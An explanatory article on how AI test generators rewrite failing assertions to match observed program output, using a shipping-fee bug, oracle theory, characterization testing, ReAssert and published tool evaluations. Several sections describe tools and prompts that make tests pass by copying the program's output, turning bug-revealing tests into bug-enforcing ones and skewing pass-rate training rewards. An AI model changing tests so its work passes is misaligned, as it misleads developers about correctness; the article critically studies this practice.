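# Rewriting failing assertions in AI-generated tests to match observed output

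## What changes when a failing assertion is rewritten to match the code?

Assertion overwriting is a step in some tools that generate software tests automatically. A large language model writes a test that includes an expected result, and the tool runs it. If the software returns a different result, the tool replaces the expected result with the returned one, and the test passes from then on. Tool builders do this because language models sometimes get expected results wrong, and a test that fails for that reason wastes a developer's time without revealing a bug. But when the model is right and the software is wrong, overwriting replaces a correct expected result with a faulty one.

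### The parts of a unit test

A unit test checks one small piece of a program, usually a single function, in isolation. *TOGA* (Dinella, Ryan and colleagues, 2021), which presents a neural method for writing such checks, splits the unit test into two parts. The test prefix sets up the input and calls the code, and the test oracle decides whether the outcome is right. The oracle is most often an assertion, a line that compares the program's output with an expected value and fails the test if they differ.

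Suppose a shop's policy is to ship orders of 50 or more for free and charge 5 for shipping on all others. In the code, the programmer wrote "more than 50" by mistake.

```python
def shipping_fee(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The function charges 5 on an order of exactly 50, when it should charge nothing, and is correct for every other order. A language model given the policy now writes two tests.

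```python
def test_order_of_50():
    fee = shipping_fee(50)
    assert fee == 0

def test_order_of_49():
    fee = shipping_fee(49)
    assert fee == 4
```

In each test, the line that calls the function is the prefix and the assertion is the oracle. Both tests fail, but only the test for 50 is correct. It requires a fee of 0, and the code returns 5. The test for 49 requires a fee of 4, and the code returns 5, which is the fee under the policy. A developer can't tell from the failure reports alone which one points to a bug. The test for 49 is a false failure, meaning it fails although the code handles the order correctly.

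Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, separate the question of whether the code is correct from whether the assertion is correct. A test failure alone doesn't show which is wrong. The test for 50 has a correct assertion and fails because the code is wrong, whereas the test for 49 fails on correct behaviour because its assertion is wrong.

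### Where the right answer comes from

Anyone judging which failure matters needs to get the right fee from somewhere other than the function. Testers call this the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines it as the challenge of distinguishing a system's desired behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. The paper traces the term "test oracle" to work William Howden published in 1978. In a 1981 passage that the testing blog DevelopSense reproduces, Howden described the oracle as an external mechanism for checking output, which might consist of tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results or informal descriptions of requirements.

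The problem is small for the shop because one sentence of policy settles every case. Few programs come with such a sentence, and Barr and colleagues observe that in most industrial testing, the tester has no formal specification and has to check outputs by hand.

Some substitutes for specifying the correct output take less work, but several of them miss the shop's bug. Watching for crashes doesn't help, because `shipping_fee` never crashes. A tester can also check a metamorphic relation, a rule that links the results of several runs without specifying the result of any one run. For example, the fee for a larger order should never be higher than the fee for a smaller one, but the faulty function satisfies this rule. Comparing the function with a second version by another programmer would expose the bug if that programmer had read the policy more carefully. Otherwise, somebody has to supply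 the correct fee for an order of exactly 50.

A **specification oracle** takes its expected value from a description of what the code should do. Both of the model's assertions are of this kind, including the wrong one, which the model got by misapplying a good description.

A **regression oracle** uses output recorded from a run of the code as the expected value for later versions. It is meant to catch regressions, which occur when a change breaks behaviour that used to work. Barr and colleagues note that this approach assumes the previous version can serve as the oracle for existing functionality. *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction*, a 2026 paper on predicting oracle verdicts, states that such tests detect later drift but cannot reveal faults already present in the version that supplied the values.

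Dinella and colleagues illustrate that limit with a stack, a data structure where "push" adds an item and "pop" removes the latest one. In their example, the body of "pop" is empty, so it does nothing. A test pushes one item, calls "pop", and checks whether the stack is empty, as it should be. EvoSuite, an older Java test generator that does not use a language model, would run this code, observe that the stack still holds an item, and write an assertion that the stack is not empty. That assertion passes, but it treats the bug as correct behavior.

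### Overwriting the two tests

Assertion overwriting turns a specification oracle into a regression oracle at the moment the specification oracle fails. Moradi Dakhel, Nikanjam and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Test Generation Using Pre-trained Large Language Models and Mutation Testing*, built a tool that does this, and *YATE* (2025) presents another that immediately replaces explicit strings and numbers with the outcome of the run. In the shop both calls returned 5, so a tool of this kind gives both tests the same last line:

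```python
    assert fee == 5
```

Both tests now pass. For the order of 49, the rewrite corrected the model's mistake, and the test will now fail if someone accidentally raises the fee to 6 or lets orders of 40 or more ship free. For the order of 50, the tool removed the only line in the test suite that contradicted the bug. The policy entitles that customer to free shipping, but the suite now has a passing test for charging them.

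Barr and colleagues have vocabulary that makes the exchange exact. They imagine a "ground truth", an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer. If D is a real test oracle, G the ground truth and *a* a piece of observed behaviour, then

- D is *sound* if D(*a*) ⇒ G(*a*), so that D accepts only correct behaviour;
- D is *complete* if G(*a*) ⇒ D(*a*), so that D accepts all correct behaviour.

The original test for 50 is sound and complete on the single input it covers. Overwriting its expected value with 5 makes it neither, because the test then accepts a fee of 5 and rejects the correct fee of 0. Rewriting has the opposite effect on the test for 49, which was neither sound nor complete with an expected value of 4 and is both with 5. The wrong 5 in the test for 50 is harder for a developer to notice than the wrong 4 was, because the test now passes, while the 4 caused a failure that somebody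 might have looked into.

Now suppose a customer complains and a programmer changes `>` to `>=`. The function then returns 0 for an order of 50, as the policy requires. The test for 49 still passes, but the test for 50 fails because its expected value is 5. The suite, which had passed since the assertion was overwritten, now fails because of the change that made the code correct.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, describe what happens when a test expects buggy behavior and the bug is later fixed. The test fails, and the programmer has to decide whether the failure is a regression or a wrong test, which can mean reviewing recent changes to both the code and the tests. A programmer who trusts the suite could even put the bug back.

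The rewritten test reported a change in behaviour, as a regression oracle should, but the assumption behind the oracle failed. Barr and colleagues reason that when a modification only corrects the code, the desired functionality stays the same, so the oracle for the old version can serve the new one. That holds for the model's original 0, which would still have been correct after the fix, but not for the recorded 5, which described the very behaviour the fix had to change.

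### Four outcomes

Charoosaei and colleagues classify a test by running it on a faulty and a corrected version of the code. Each run can pass or fail, which gives four classes, and the shop has an example of each.

| Class | On the faulty code | On the corrected code | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | fails | passes | order of 50, expected value 0 |
| Fault-enforcing | passes | fails | order of 50, expected value 5 |
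| Weak | passes | passes | order of 49, expected value 5 |
| Invalid | fails | fails | order of 49, expected value 4 |

A test is weak relative to a particular fault. The test for 49 cannot distinguish `>` from `>=`, since both versions charge that order 5, but it would catch the accidental fee of 6. An invalid test may have the right expected value and still fail on both versions because its prefix is broken or it makes a false assumption about the environment.

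The table also shows how overwriting affects any test that has a sound prefix and compares one output with one expected value, assuming the code is deterministic. Let *e* be the expected value, *f* the faulty code's output and *c* the corrected code's output. The test is fault-revealing if *e* = *c* and *f* ≠ *c*, fault-enforcing if *e* = *f* and *f* ≠ *c*, weak if all three are equal, and invalid if *e* differs from both *f* and *c*. When a tool overwrites the assertion on the faulty code, it sets *e* to *f*, so the test can only be weak (if *f* = *c*) or fault-enforcing (if *f* ≠ *c*).

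Every fault-revealing test of this form has *f* ≠ *c*, so overwriting always makes it fault-enforcing. An invalid test can become either weak or fault-enforcing. The one for 49 became weak because both versions return 5 there. If the model had written a test for 50 with expected value 4, the fee would have been wrong, and overwriting would have changed it to 5, making the test fault-enforcing. Many generators keep only tests that pass on the code they are given. Charoosaei and colleagues derive the same two classes from this rule, because when that code is faulty, every test kept is weak or fault-enforcing.

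Sorting tests this way requires a corrected version of the code, which a generator doesn't have when it writes the tests. Charoosaei and colleagues instead took changes that developers had already merged into real projects, treated the merged code as correct, and planted small faults in it. They gave the language model the code from before the change and the faulty version of the changed code, but not the correct version, and let it revise its tests after running them. In SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, one planted fault inverted a check for a missing optimizer. The model wrote a test asserting that the default call raises an error, so the test passes on the faulty code and fails once the fault is removed.

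### Two identical assertions

After overwriting, the oracles for 49 and 50 are the same line of code, character for character, but only the one for 49 is supported by the shop's policy. The one for 50 is based solely on a run of the function. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal (2026) note that any two oracles can look identical and rest on different grounds. They propose asking what one would point to in defending a verdict, and sort the possible answers into seven sources of authority. A developer could defend the original test of an order of 50 by pointing to the policy, but could defend the rewritten one only by pointing to a log. A descriptive name, such as "order of 50 ships free", might survive above an assertion that the fee is 5 and alert a careful reader, but nothing in the assertion itself would.

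Knowing that the model worked from a written description doesn't help much either. Mughal and Bilal warn that a defective specification can be less useful in practice than a well-tested reference implementation. The description may also come from the code itself. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a docstring, the short explanation at the head of a function, that somebody generated from buggy code. A test generator that receives only this docstring is still taking its answers from the implementation. If a tool had summarised `shipping_fee` as "free shipping for orders over 50", a model could have written the faulty expected value on its first attempt, without any assertion failing or being overwritten.

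A recorded expected value can fail when the code later changes, whereas one that the test computes with the code under test may change along with it. The assertion `shipping_fee(50) == shipping_fee(50)` passes whenever the function returns the same result twice, even if that result is wrong. Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, found a less obvious version in an air traffic control simulator. A planted fault in a speed table shrank an aircraft's holding pattern by 24%, far outside the 6% that the test allowed. The test still passed because it calculated the expected size with the simulator's own turn-radius function at the same wrong speed. The recorded 5 is harder to spot than such a computed value because it satisfies a published rule for finding suspect tests, cited by Canedo, that an expected value should be a constant that the test does not compute as it runs.

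Rewritten assertions can also distort rewards when developers train a language model on test results. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, describe a standard recipe that rewards the model's program with 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) states that this formula assumes an ideal test suite. With the two rewritten shipping tests as the suite, the faulty function earns 1 and the corrected function earns 0.

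## When is it reasonable to use a program's own output as the expected answer?

Programmers recorded program output as expected values long before language models wrote tests. They did it mostly to give some protection to legacy code, meaning code without adequate tests. They have to change such code without fully knowing what it does, and there may be no description of the correct output.

### Characterization tests

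Michael Feathers, who wrote *Working Effectively with Legacy Code*, coined the term "characterization test" for a test that documents what code actually does. *Quote characterization tests* (Garcia, 2016) reproduces the book's reasoning that in nearly every legacy system, what the system does matters more than what it should do. To write such a test, the programmer calls the code, adds an assertion certain to fail, reads the real output in the failure message and changes the assertion to expect that output.

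In *Characterization Testing*, Feathers takes the expected answer from the output of a badly written function that seems to strip HTML tags from text. The first test is named "x" and expects `null`, because the programmer doesn't yet know what to expect. The test fails, and the message shows that the function returned "plain text". The programmer pastes that string into the assertion and renames the test to describe the behaviour.

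Feathers admits that this feels like cheating, but argues that the test becomes useful as soon as somebody restructures the function, because it shows at once whether the behaviour has changed. Users may also depend on the existing behaviour, and early in Feathers's career some complained about a bug fix for that reason. Feathers concludes that a system in production in a way "becomes its own specification". On this view, even the shop's wrong fee of 5 on an order of exactly 50 might be worth recording, because a refund calculation may rely on it and whoever changes the fee ought to find out.

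Feathers would often leave a test of odd behaviour in place, but only if nobody has determined that the behaviour is a bug. Somebody who has read the shop's policy knows that it is one, so the advice doesn't apply.

ploeh blog's *Empirical characterization testing* (2025) defends the practice of starting with an assertion that must fail. Seeing the failure checks the test itself, because programmers surprisingly often write assertions that can't fail. The article raises a concern about the next step, editing the test to make it pass, since the programmer could replace a proper assertion with an empty one. It describes a variation in which the programmer writes the assertion they believe is correct, sees it pass, and then briefly sabotages the code to see it fail. This version keeps the programmer's own expectation and has no step for copying in the program's output.

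### Golden masters and snapshots

Learn Agile Practices' *Characterization Tests for Legacy code* lists "golden master", "snapshot testing" and "approval testing" as other names for characterization testing. Programmers tend to use these names when they store a large output whole, such as a web page or a PDF, instead of writing one value into an assertion. The first run saves the output to a file, and later runs compare their output with that file. Dates and other values that change from run to run will make the comparison fail unless the tester masks them.

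In Jest, a testing framework for JavaScript, the command `jest --updateSnapshot` re-records every snapshot that fails during the run, so it overwrites assertions on request. After a programmer fixed the shop's bug, the command would replace a recorded fee of 5 with the correct 0, but it would also save a fee of 6 that somebody had introduced by accident. To catch such mistakes, a person has to read the differences and decide whether the change was intended.

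### Randoop and EvoSuite

Randoop and EvoSuite automatically generate tests for Java code and turn the results they observe into assertions. Randoop builds random sequences of method calls, runs them and extends them with further calls. EvoSuite begins with random tests and repeatedly recombines and alters them so that together they execute more of the code. Neither tool starts with an expected value, so recording the output doesn't replace one.

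### ReAssert

Expected values go out of date when developers change the software on purpose, whether the values were recorded from output or written by hand. *ReAssert* (Daniel, Jagannath and colleagues) describes a tool, first presented in 2009, that suggests repairs for the resulting test failures. In its example, a shopping cart holds two red pens at $3 each and a coupon that gives one pen free with another, so the test expects a total of 3.0. The shop then limits the coupon to black pens, and a developer correctly updates the code. The total becomes 6.0, and the test fails because its expected value is out of date.

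ReAssert reruns the failing test with modified assertion methods that capture the expected and actual values. It uses the stack trace, the list of method calls in progress at the failure, to find the line to edit. Then it looks for a repair strategy that fits, recompiles the test and runs it again. It stops when the test passes, when no strategy applies or when it reaches a limit, by default ten repairs. There are seven strategies:

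| What ReAssert changes | What the test expected | What the repaired test expects |
|---|---|---|
| A literal value | the total is 3.0 | the total is 6.0 |
| The assertion method | `assertFalse(x)` | `assertTrue(x)` |
| A comparison | `x < y` | `x >= y` |
| The method it checks | the collection is empty | the collection has 5 items |
| One assertion, split into several | two objects are equal | separate properties have the observed values |
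| A value passed to a shared helper | the helper receives 3.0 | the helper receives 6.0 |
| The handling of an exception | the call returns normally | the call throws the observed exception |

Splitting an assertion is useful when the two complex objects it compares differ in only a few properties. JFreeChart, a charting library, changed the default spacing around a plot from 0 to 4, which broke a test that compared the whole spacing object with a "zero" object. ReAssert suggested separate assertions for the top, bottom, left and right. The project's developers had kept a single comparison and replaced the expected object with one whose four values were 4.

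ReAssert applies none of these repairs without the developer's approval, which Daniel and colleagues made one of their design criteria. It shows the failing test and the repaired one side by side, and the developer can accept, edit or reject the repair. In the case studies, researchers on three software projects used ReAssert on 37 failing tests and accepted 29 of the repairs. The other eight failures all came from regressions in the software, so applying every repair automatically would have made those eight tests accept broken behaviour.

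The accepted repairs are good evidence for recording. In one project, a program checker called Basset, tests each contained seven numbers that were hard to calculate in advance but reasonably easy to check afterwards. By accepting 15 repairs, the developers replaced 105 of these numbers without rerunning each test by hand. Developers on another project left the expected content of new tests blank and let ReAssert fill it in, much as Feathers would replace a `null`.

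Daniel and colleagues also ran a study with 18 people, most of them students, who changed a shopping cart program to meet new requirements and then repaired its tests. Half of them had ReAssert. The other nine never saw its suggestions, so their repairs give cleaner evidence of whether those suggestions are sensible. ReAssert would have made all 73 of their failing tests pass, and 67 of its repairs matched the participants' own. So after deliberately changing a program, developers would usually copy the new output into the test anyway.

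Participants with ReAssert in the study introduced 12 bugs into the program, compared with 8 in the other group. The groups were too small for this to establish much, but Daniel and colleagues suggest that over-reliance on the tool may have contributed to the difference. Most participants who gave feedback worried that the tool could make developers careless.

ReAssert was much better at repairing generated tests than handwritten ones. When Daniel and colleagues ran old tests on newer versions of open-source projects, it repaired 45% of the failures in handwritten tests and 97% in tests generated by Randoop, although the 97% includes 203 repairs that the tests' version of the JUnit framework could not express. When they made small artificial changes to the code to imitate software evolution, ReAssert had a strategy for 85% of the resulting failures in handwritten tests and 98% in Randoop's.

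Those high rates are less reassuring than they look, because a repair strategy works equally well when a fault caused the failure. One planted change altered how the Time and Money library compares dates. The original test asserted that 19 December 2003 comes before 20 December 2003, and ReAssert's repair asserts that it does not. A developer would reject that repair immediately, but it satisfies every condition the tool can check.

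### Assuming that the current version is correct

Shamshiri (2016) states in *Automated Unit Testing of Evolving Software* that regression oracles are based on the assumption that the current version is correct and the aim is to avoid changes in its behaviour. Treating the current version as correct can be reasonable in practice even if the code has bugs. For Feathers, it is enough to have a reason to preserve what the code does, such as users who depend on it. With ReAssert, the developer supplies the reason by looking at the new output and accepting it.

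Shamshiri, Just and colleagues (2015), in *Do Automatically Generated Unit Tests Find Real Faults?*, measured how well recorded assertions work when the assumption does hold. They used Defects4J, a collection of 357 real faults from five open-source Java projects, each with a buggy and a fixed version of the code. They generated tests from the fixed version with Randoop, EvoSuite and the commercial generator AgitarOne, so the recorded answers came from code in which someone had already corrected the fault. They then ran the tests on the buggy version to see which ones revealed the fault.

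Together the three tools found 199 of the 357 faults (55.7%). EvoSuite found 145, AgitarOne 130 and Randoop 93. Luck played a large part, since only 19.9% of the individual test suites detected their fault. Shamshiri and colleagues generated ten suites per fault with EvoSuite, and all ten caught the fault in just 38 cases. On average, 21% of Randoop's tests were flaky, meaning they could fail even on the version they were generated from, and the researchers had to remove them first.

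Of the 199 faults, 146 made an assertion fail and 109 caused an unexpected exception or a timeout. Since 56 faults did both, the tools found 90 only through assertions on recorded values. One of these was in code for reading numbers, which recognised the hexadecimal prefix "0x" but not "0X". EvoSuite happened to try the string "-0XeD" on the fixed version and recorded the correct result, -237, which the buggy version could not produce.

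The 55.7% figure is the share of bugs these tools would catch if a developer reintroduced them into corrected code, not the share of existing bugs the tools can find. One of the easiest faults in the collection was a method that returned `true` when it should return `false`. Every generated suite caught it because the tools had recorded `false` from the fixed version. If they had been run on the buggy version, they would have recorded `true` as the expected answer, and the tests would have missed the bug.

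In *On the Effectiveness of Manual and Automatic Unit Test Generation*, Serra, Grano and colleagues ran three Java test generators on the defective and fixed versions of 15 classes from the Freenet project, where handwritten tests had exposed 14 defects. With tests generated from the fixed classes, JTExpert caught seven of the 14, Randoop's regression tests caught three, and EvoSuite caught two. With tests generated from the defective classes, EvoSuite caught one and the other two caught none. All three tools therefore caught more of the known defects when the expected answers came from corrected code. The sample is small, though, and generating tests from the defective classes had some use, since JTExpert found 11 other defects that way.

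People may not catch wrong answers recorded from faulty code, even when asked to check them. In an experiment described by the EvoSuite project, 49 people wrote tests for Java classes with planted faults, either by hand or with EvoSuite's help. The tool increased the amount of code the tests executed by up to 300%, but the people using it did not find measurably more bugs.

### What a model's guess adds

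In Feathers's recipe, overwriting the first expected value loses nothing, because `null` was not a prediction. But the model used the shop's policy to predict a fee of 0 for an order of 50, so a tool that replaces that value discards an independent guess at the right fee. The guess may be wrong, like the 4 for an order of 49, so the loss depends on how accurate such guesses are.

Models can write assertions that detect changes about as well as developers' assertions do. *Do LLMs Generate Useful Test Oracles?*, by Molinelli, Di Grazia and colleagues, tested ten models on 13,866 assertions that developers had written after the models' training data ended. The researchers removed these assertions and asked the models to write new ones. Tests with the models' assertions caught 43% of small artificial changes to the code on average, compared with 45% for the developers' assertions. However, the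 models saw the source code of the methods that each test called, so their guesses weren't fully independent of it. The researchers also discarded model-written assertions that failed on the existing code before calculating the score. The 43% is therefore weak evidence of how useful the assertions that disagree with the program are, and those matter most here.

Ruberto, Perera and colleagues, in *From Implemented to Expected Behaviors*, studied such a disagreement while withholding the implementation from the language models they tested. In their example, a customer wants to fly on 20 May, give or take four days, and a faulty booking program returns 15 May. A regression test generator would record 15 May as the expected answer. The five models were given only the names and signatures in the code and five other recorded tests, one of which was also wrong. All five identified 15 May as wrong,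 since the window opens on 16 May.

Ruberto and colleagues then gave GPT-4o different mixtures of correct and incorrect example tests. It rejected the wrong date in all ten set-ups and accepted a correct date in nine. The experiment used a single invented booking program, so it can't show how often models get this right in real software, but it does show that a model can contain information about the right answer that no run of the faulty program would reveal.

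The other difference is that often nobody approves the change. With Jest and ReAssert, a developer has to run the update command or press the "Confirm" button, usually after changing the software on purpose. A generator that overwrites a failing assertion while writing the tests makes the same edit as ReAssert's literal replacement, but no requirement has changed and no developer has accepted the output. YATE justifies its rewriting as regression testing, but regression testing assumes a version that somebody has accepted. If a programmer wrote `shipping_fee` this morning, nobody has accepted its fees and no customer depends on them yet.

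## How do test generators rewrite failing assertions?

Test generators repair failing tests because models write so many of them. *YATE* includes a baseline that uses a plain prompt to ask GPT-4o-mini for tests of every class (a group of related functions, called methods) in six Java projects. The model wrote 3,232 tests, of which 367 did not compile, 1,232 compiled but failed, and 1,633 (50.5%) passed. Asking for tests of one method at a time produced nearly four times as many tests, and 53.4% of them passed. These are the results after up to five rounds in which the model saw its compilation errors and tried to fix them.

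*How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2026) gives the same figures for GPT-4o-mini and adds two other models. At best, 65.6% of DeepSeek V3's tests and 57.3% of Llama 3.3's passed. All three models date from 2024, but newer ones still write tests that fail on existing code. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, Otterson (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra write tests for five Python modules, and removed 19 tests over 14 runs because they failed on the unmodified code. This count doesn't give a failure rate, and nine of the 19 tests came from a single run.

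According to Konstantinou and colleagues, wrong expected values are probably the main reason tests compile and then fail. When they inspected failing tests by hand, they also found broken setups. In several cases the model had misconfigured a mock, a stand-in for another component that the code depends on. They found it difficult to tell the two causes apart. This matters for any tool that edits the expected value, because if the setup is wrong, the program's output comes from a scenario the test wasn't meant to check.

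A failing test may still contain a useful input. *TestART* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a method that shortens Java class names. EvoSuite tried the input "[L2", which missed one branch of the code. ChatGPT-3.5 tried "[Ljava.lang.String;", Java's internal name for an array of strings, which reached the branch. But its test didn't compile because another line passed a bare `null` where Java needed to know the type. Changing this to `(String) null` made the test run without altering the expected value the model had written.

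Repairs like that leave the oracle alone. Assertion overwriting starts at the next stage, when a test runs and the program disagrees with it.

### Overwriting by rule

The shortest procedure is in MuTAP, the Python tool that Moradi Dakhel and colleagues built. MuTAP shows the model a function, without any description of what the function should do, and asks for tests. The model gets a chance to fix syntax errors in its answer. Then a procedure named IntendedBehaviorFixer compares each assertion with the function:

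```
for each test:
    observed = function(test.input)
    if observed != test.expected:
        test.expected = observed
```

Rewriting the assertions takes 0.38 seconds on average, out of about 40 seconds for each function, because it doesn't require another call to the model. The published pseudocode stores the function's return value in a variable named `expected_output`, which treats that value as correct before it is compared with the one in the assertion.

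MuTAP tries to raise the mutation score, which is the share of small artificial changes to the code, called mutants, that make at least one test fail. Moradi Dakhel and colleagues had a good reason to remove wrong expected values, because an assertion with one can fail on a mutant even if it doesn't detect the change, which inflates the score. Between 60% and 64% of the assertions in the first batch had wrong expected values, and the procedure repaired 82% to 87% of these. The models were Codex and Llama 2, both long out of date, and they were given only the code.

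The functions in those experiments were reference solutions from a benchmark of 164 programming problems and five student assignments. The researchers trusted these solutions to be correct, so a mismatch meant that the model was wrong and that copying the function's output was right. The resulting tests caught as many as 1,623 of 1,710 faulty student submissions (94.9%). But the procedure doesn't check that the function is correct. If a student ran MuTAP on a faulty submission, it would use the faulty output as the expected value.

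If some mutants survive, MuTAP also passes the rewritten tests back to the model, along with one surviving mutant, and asks for a test that detects it. Only 11% to 23% of the assertions from this round were wrong. Moradi Dakhel and colleagues suggest that the rewritten tests helped by showing the model the intended behaviour. But with the shop's faulty function, they would show the model that an order of 50 costs 5 to ship, and it could reasonably apply that rule in new tests.

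Java tools have to handle more kinds of assertion. TestART, the tool built by Gu and colleagues, runs each test, reads the error and looks for a matching template:

| What goes wrong | What TestART does |
|---|---|
| The test uses a class it has not imported | Adds the import |
| A check for true, false, null or not null fails | Swaps it for the opposite check |
| An equality assertion fails | Replaces the expected value with the actual value from the test report |
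| A line throws an exception (a signal that something went wrong) | Wraps the line in code that catches this exception |
| A line throws a different exception from the one the test catches | Adds code that catches the new one too |

Only the first template leaves the oracle unchanged. Failed equality assertions accounted for 40% of runtime errors, and TestART repaired 65% of those. Failed checks for true, false and null made up another 25%, and TestART repaired almost all of them. Swapping one of these checks records the program's output as fully as replacing a value does, because a true-or-false answer has only one alternative. TestART makes these edits without a developer's approval, whereas ReAssert proposes them, among others, to a developer.

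Two other features of *TestART* make it harder to challenge the program's output. Before asking for tests, the tool strips comments from the source code, partly because a comment that contradicts the code can mislead the model. But such a contradiction may also be the only visible sign of a bug. If a comment in `shipping_fee` had stated that orders of 50 or more ship free, the model would not have seen it. After the repairs, TestART replaces the model's tests in the conversation with the repaired ones, so that the model continues as if it had written them. The model's original expected value is then gone from both the conversation and the test.

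YATE combines rules of this kind with help from the model. Its oracle-fixing stage, in simplified form, works like this:

```
for each failing test:
    if a literal value is wrong:
        write in the observed value
    if a true/false or null check fails:
        reverse the check
    if the test throws an exception:
        expect that exception
    if an expected exception does not occur:
        expect no exception
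    repeat up to 3 times while the test still fails:
        send the error log to the model and ask for a repair
    undo any change that stops the test from compiling
```

By default, YATE won't write an exception into a test if the exception comes from misuse of a mock, since the mistake is then probably in the test. It has no such exclusion for ordinary values, so if a badly configured mock makes the program return 0 instead of 12, YATE writes the 0 into the assertion.

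The two Java tools treat crashes differently. Suppose another bug made `shipping_fee` crash on an order of 50, and a test contained only `assert shipping_fee(50) == 0`. TestART's template would catch the exception and let the test pass. Once somebody fixed the bug, the function would return 0 and the test would still pass, which makes it a weak test. YATE would rewrite the test to require the crash, which makes it a fault-enforcing test because it would fail once somebody fixed the bug.

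*YATE* justifies its rules by arguing that it is hard to tell whether a passing assertion should fail, but easy in regression testing to make a failing assertion pass by observing the program's output. The second task is easy only because regression testing assumes that the program is right whenever its output contradicts an assertion.

### How much the rules raise the scores

With YATE, 90.2% of the class-level tests passed (4,462 of 4,948), compared with 50.5% for the plain prompt. Better compilation explains only a little of the difference. Among the tests that compiled, 57% passed with the plain prompt and 95% with YATE. The contrast was greatest in a project that connects programs to the Binance cryptocurrency exchange. There, 509 of the plain prompt's 515 tests compiled but only 73 passed, while 825 of YATE's 840 tests passed.

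Those figures cover the whole tool, which also plans its tests, gives the model more of the surrounding code and asks for extra tests of whatever the first batch missed. *YATE* also reports an ablation, which changes one component at a time to measure its effect. One version replaced oracle fixing with the plain prompt's feedback, so the model saw the error log and tried again up to five times. The mutation score fell from 41.4% to 31.9%, and line coverage, the share of code lines that the tests run, fell from 60.7% to 49.3%.

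The ablation replaces the oracle-fixing component with ordinary feedback instead of removing it. The 9.5-point difference in mutation score is therefore between two ways of repairing a test, and it doesn't measure how much oracle fixing adds over leaving failing assertions alone. It is also unclear how much the ordinary feedback did to repair failing assertions. *YATE* describes it as an attempt to fix tests that don't compile, while Konstantinou and colleagues describe a version that sends back any error from running the tests.

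The ablation in *YATE* overstates how much branch coverage the tool loses without oracle fixing. Branch coverage is the share of outcomes at the code's decision points, such as both sides of an `if`, that the tests exercise. The ablation compares 34.3% without oracle fixing to 51.1% for the complete tool, a loss of about 17 points. Elsewhere, *YATE* reports 51.1% as the result for prompting method by method and 44.3% as the class-level result. The ablation used class-level prompts, so the loss is 10 points.

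The researchers removed every test that still failed before calculating any of these scores. The lines a test reaches therefore count toward coverage only if the test passes, so rewriting failing assertions has an immediate effect on coverage.

The benefit also varies with the model. Compared with the plain prompt, the complete tool raised the class-level mutation score by 19 points for GPT-4o-mini, about 10 for DeepSeek V3 and 7 for GPT-4.1. Current models may well gain even less, since they need less help with compiling and setup.

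In Gu and colleagues' evaluation, ChatGPT-3.5 alone produced passing tests for 49.9% of 8,192 Java methods, and for 78.6% with TestART's template-based repairs. ChatUniTest, which uses the same model and relies mainly on it for repairs, reached 60.1%. Gu and colleagues explain that a model tends to repeat its own errors when it tries to correct them, whereas a template does the same thing every time. But when a repair replaces an expected value with the program's output, the assertion passes whether or not that output is right, so the pass rate doesn't show whether the repair fixed a mistake in the test or recorded a bug in the program.

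### Sending the failure back to the model

Other generators give the model the failure message and ask it to change the test. Prompts vary in how much freedom they leave the model, and the one in *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) leaves very little. It describes a failed equality check with the pattern "expected:error_value but was:correct_value" and instructs the model to replace the first value with the second. When a true-or-false check fails, the model has to swap `assertTrue` and `assertFalse`. The rule is the same as MuTAP's, except that the model makes the edit, and the pattern labels the program's output as correct.

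CoverUp, a Python tool, leaves more of the repair to the model. It finds code that no test has run, shows it to the model and asks for tests. If a test fails, the next prompt includes part of the error message and the request "Modify the test to correct it" (Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger, 2024). The model may change the expected value, choose another input, repair the setup or drop the assertion.

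Sometimes changing the expected value is the right fix. In one of Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger's examples, a program invents people with random blood types. The model's test listed two of the valid types with the digit zero, as "0+" and "0-", but the program uses the letter O. The test failed only when one of those two types came up, so CoverUp runs each test several times to expose such mistakes and then gives the model a chance to correct them.

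CoverUp allows up to three prompts. Of the tests it accepted, 60.3% came from the first prompt, 27.2% from the second and 12.4% from the third. Some of the later successes followed an attempt that had no wrong assertion but failed to raise coverage. When Altmayer Pizzorno and Berger turned off only the error feedback, combined line and branch coverage dropped by 16 points, more than when they turned off either of the tool's other main components. They don't separate wrong assertions from other errors, so the drop shows the effect of all error feedback, not just of rewriting expected values.

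A more recent tool, MockMill, repeats the cycle until every test passes or it reaches a retry limit. *Improving LLM-Driven Test Generation by Learning from Mocking Information* (2026) states the tool's assumption that, in regression testing, a failure is caused by the test and not by the component under test. Users can still inspect failing tests by hand if they suspect a bug. On repeated attempts, the model has to change its approach significantly.

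A model given the policy might well detect that its original assertion was right, but these tools give it no good way to report this. MockMill forbids explanations and comments in the answer, and CoverUp requests only the complete Python code. A model that judges the program to be wrong can return the same test, which counts as another failure, or write one that matches the program's behavior.

### Discarding tests that fail

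Meta's TestGen-LLM makes no attempt to repair a test. Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta*, describe three filters that a new test has to get through:

```
if the test does not build:                  discard it
if it does not pass five times out of five:  discard it
if it does not raise coverage:               discard it
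otherwise:                                   offer it to an engineer
```

Alshahwan and colleagues discard every failing test. They acknowledge that such a test may have found a fault, but they consider a wrong assertion more likely, and they wanted a fully automatic process and had no automatic way to tell the two apart. In an evaluation on two Instagram products, 75% of the tests built, 57% passed reliably and 25% raised coverage, so about 18% built but then failed or gave inconsistent results.

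Engineers reviewed the tests that passed the filters and accepted 73% of TestGen-LLM's recommendations at company events for writing tests. This adds human approval, which rule-based overwriting lacks, but only after filtering. An engineer who knew the shop's policy could have confirmed that an order of 50 should ship free, but the process would have deleted that test before the engineer saw it.

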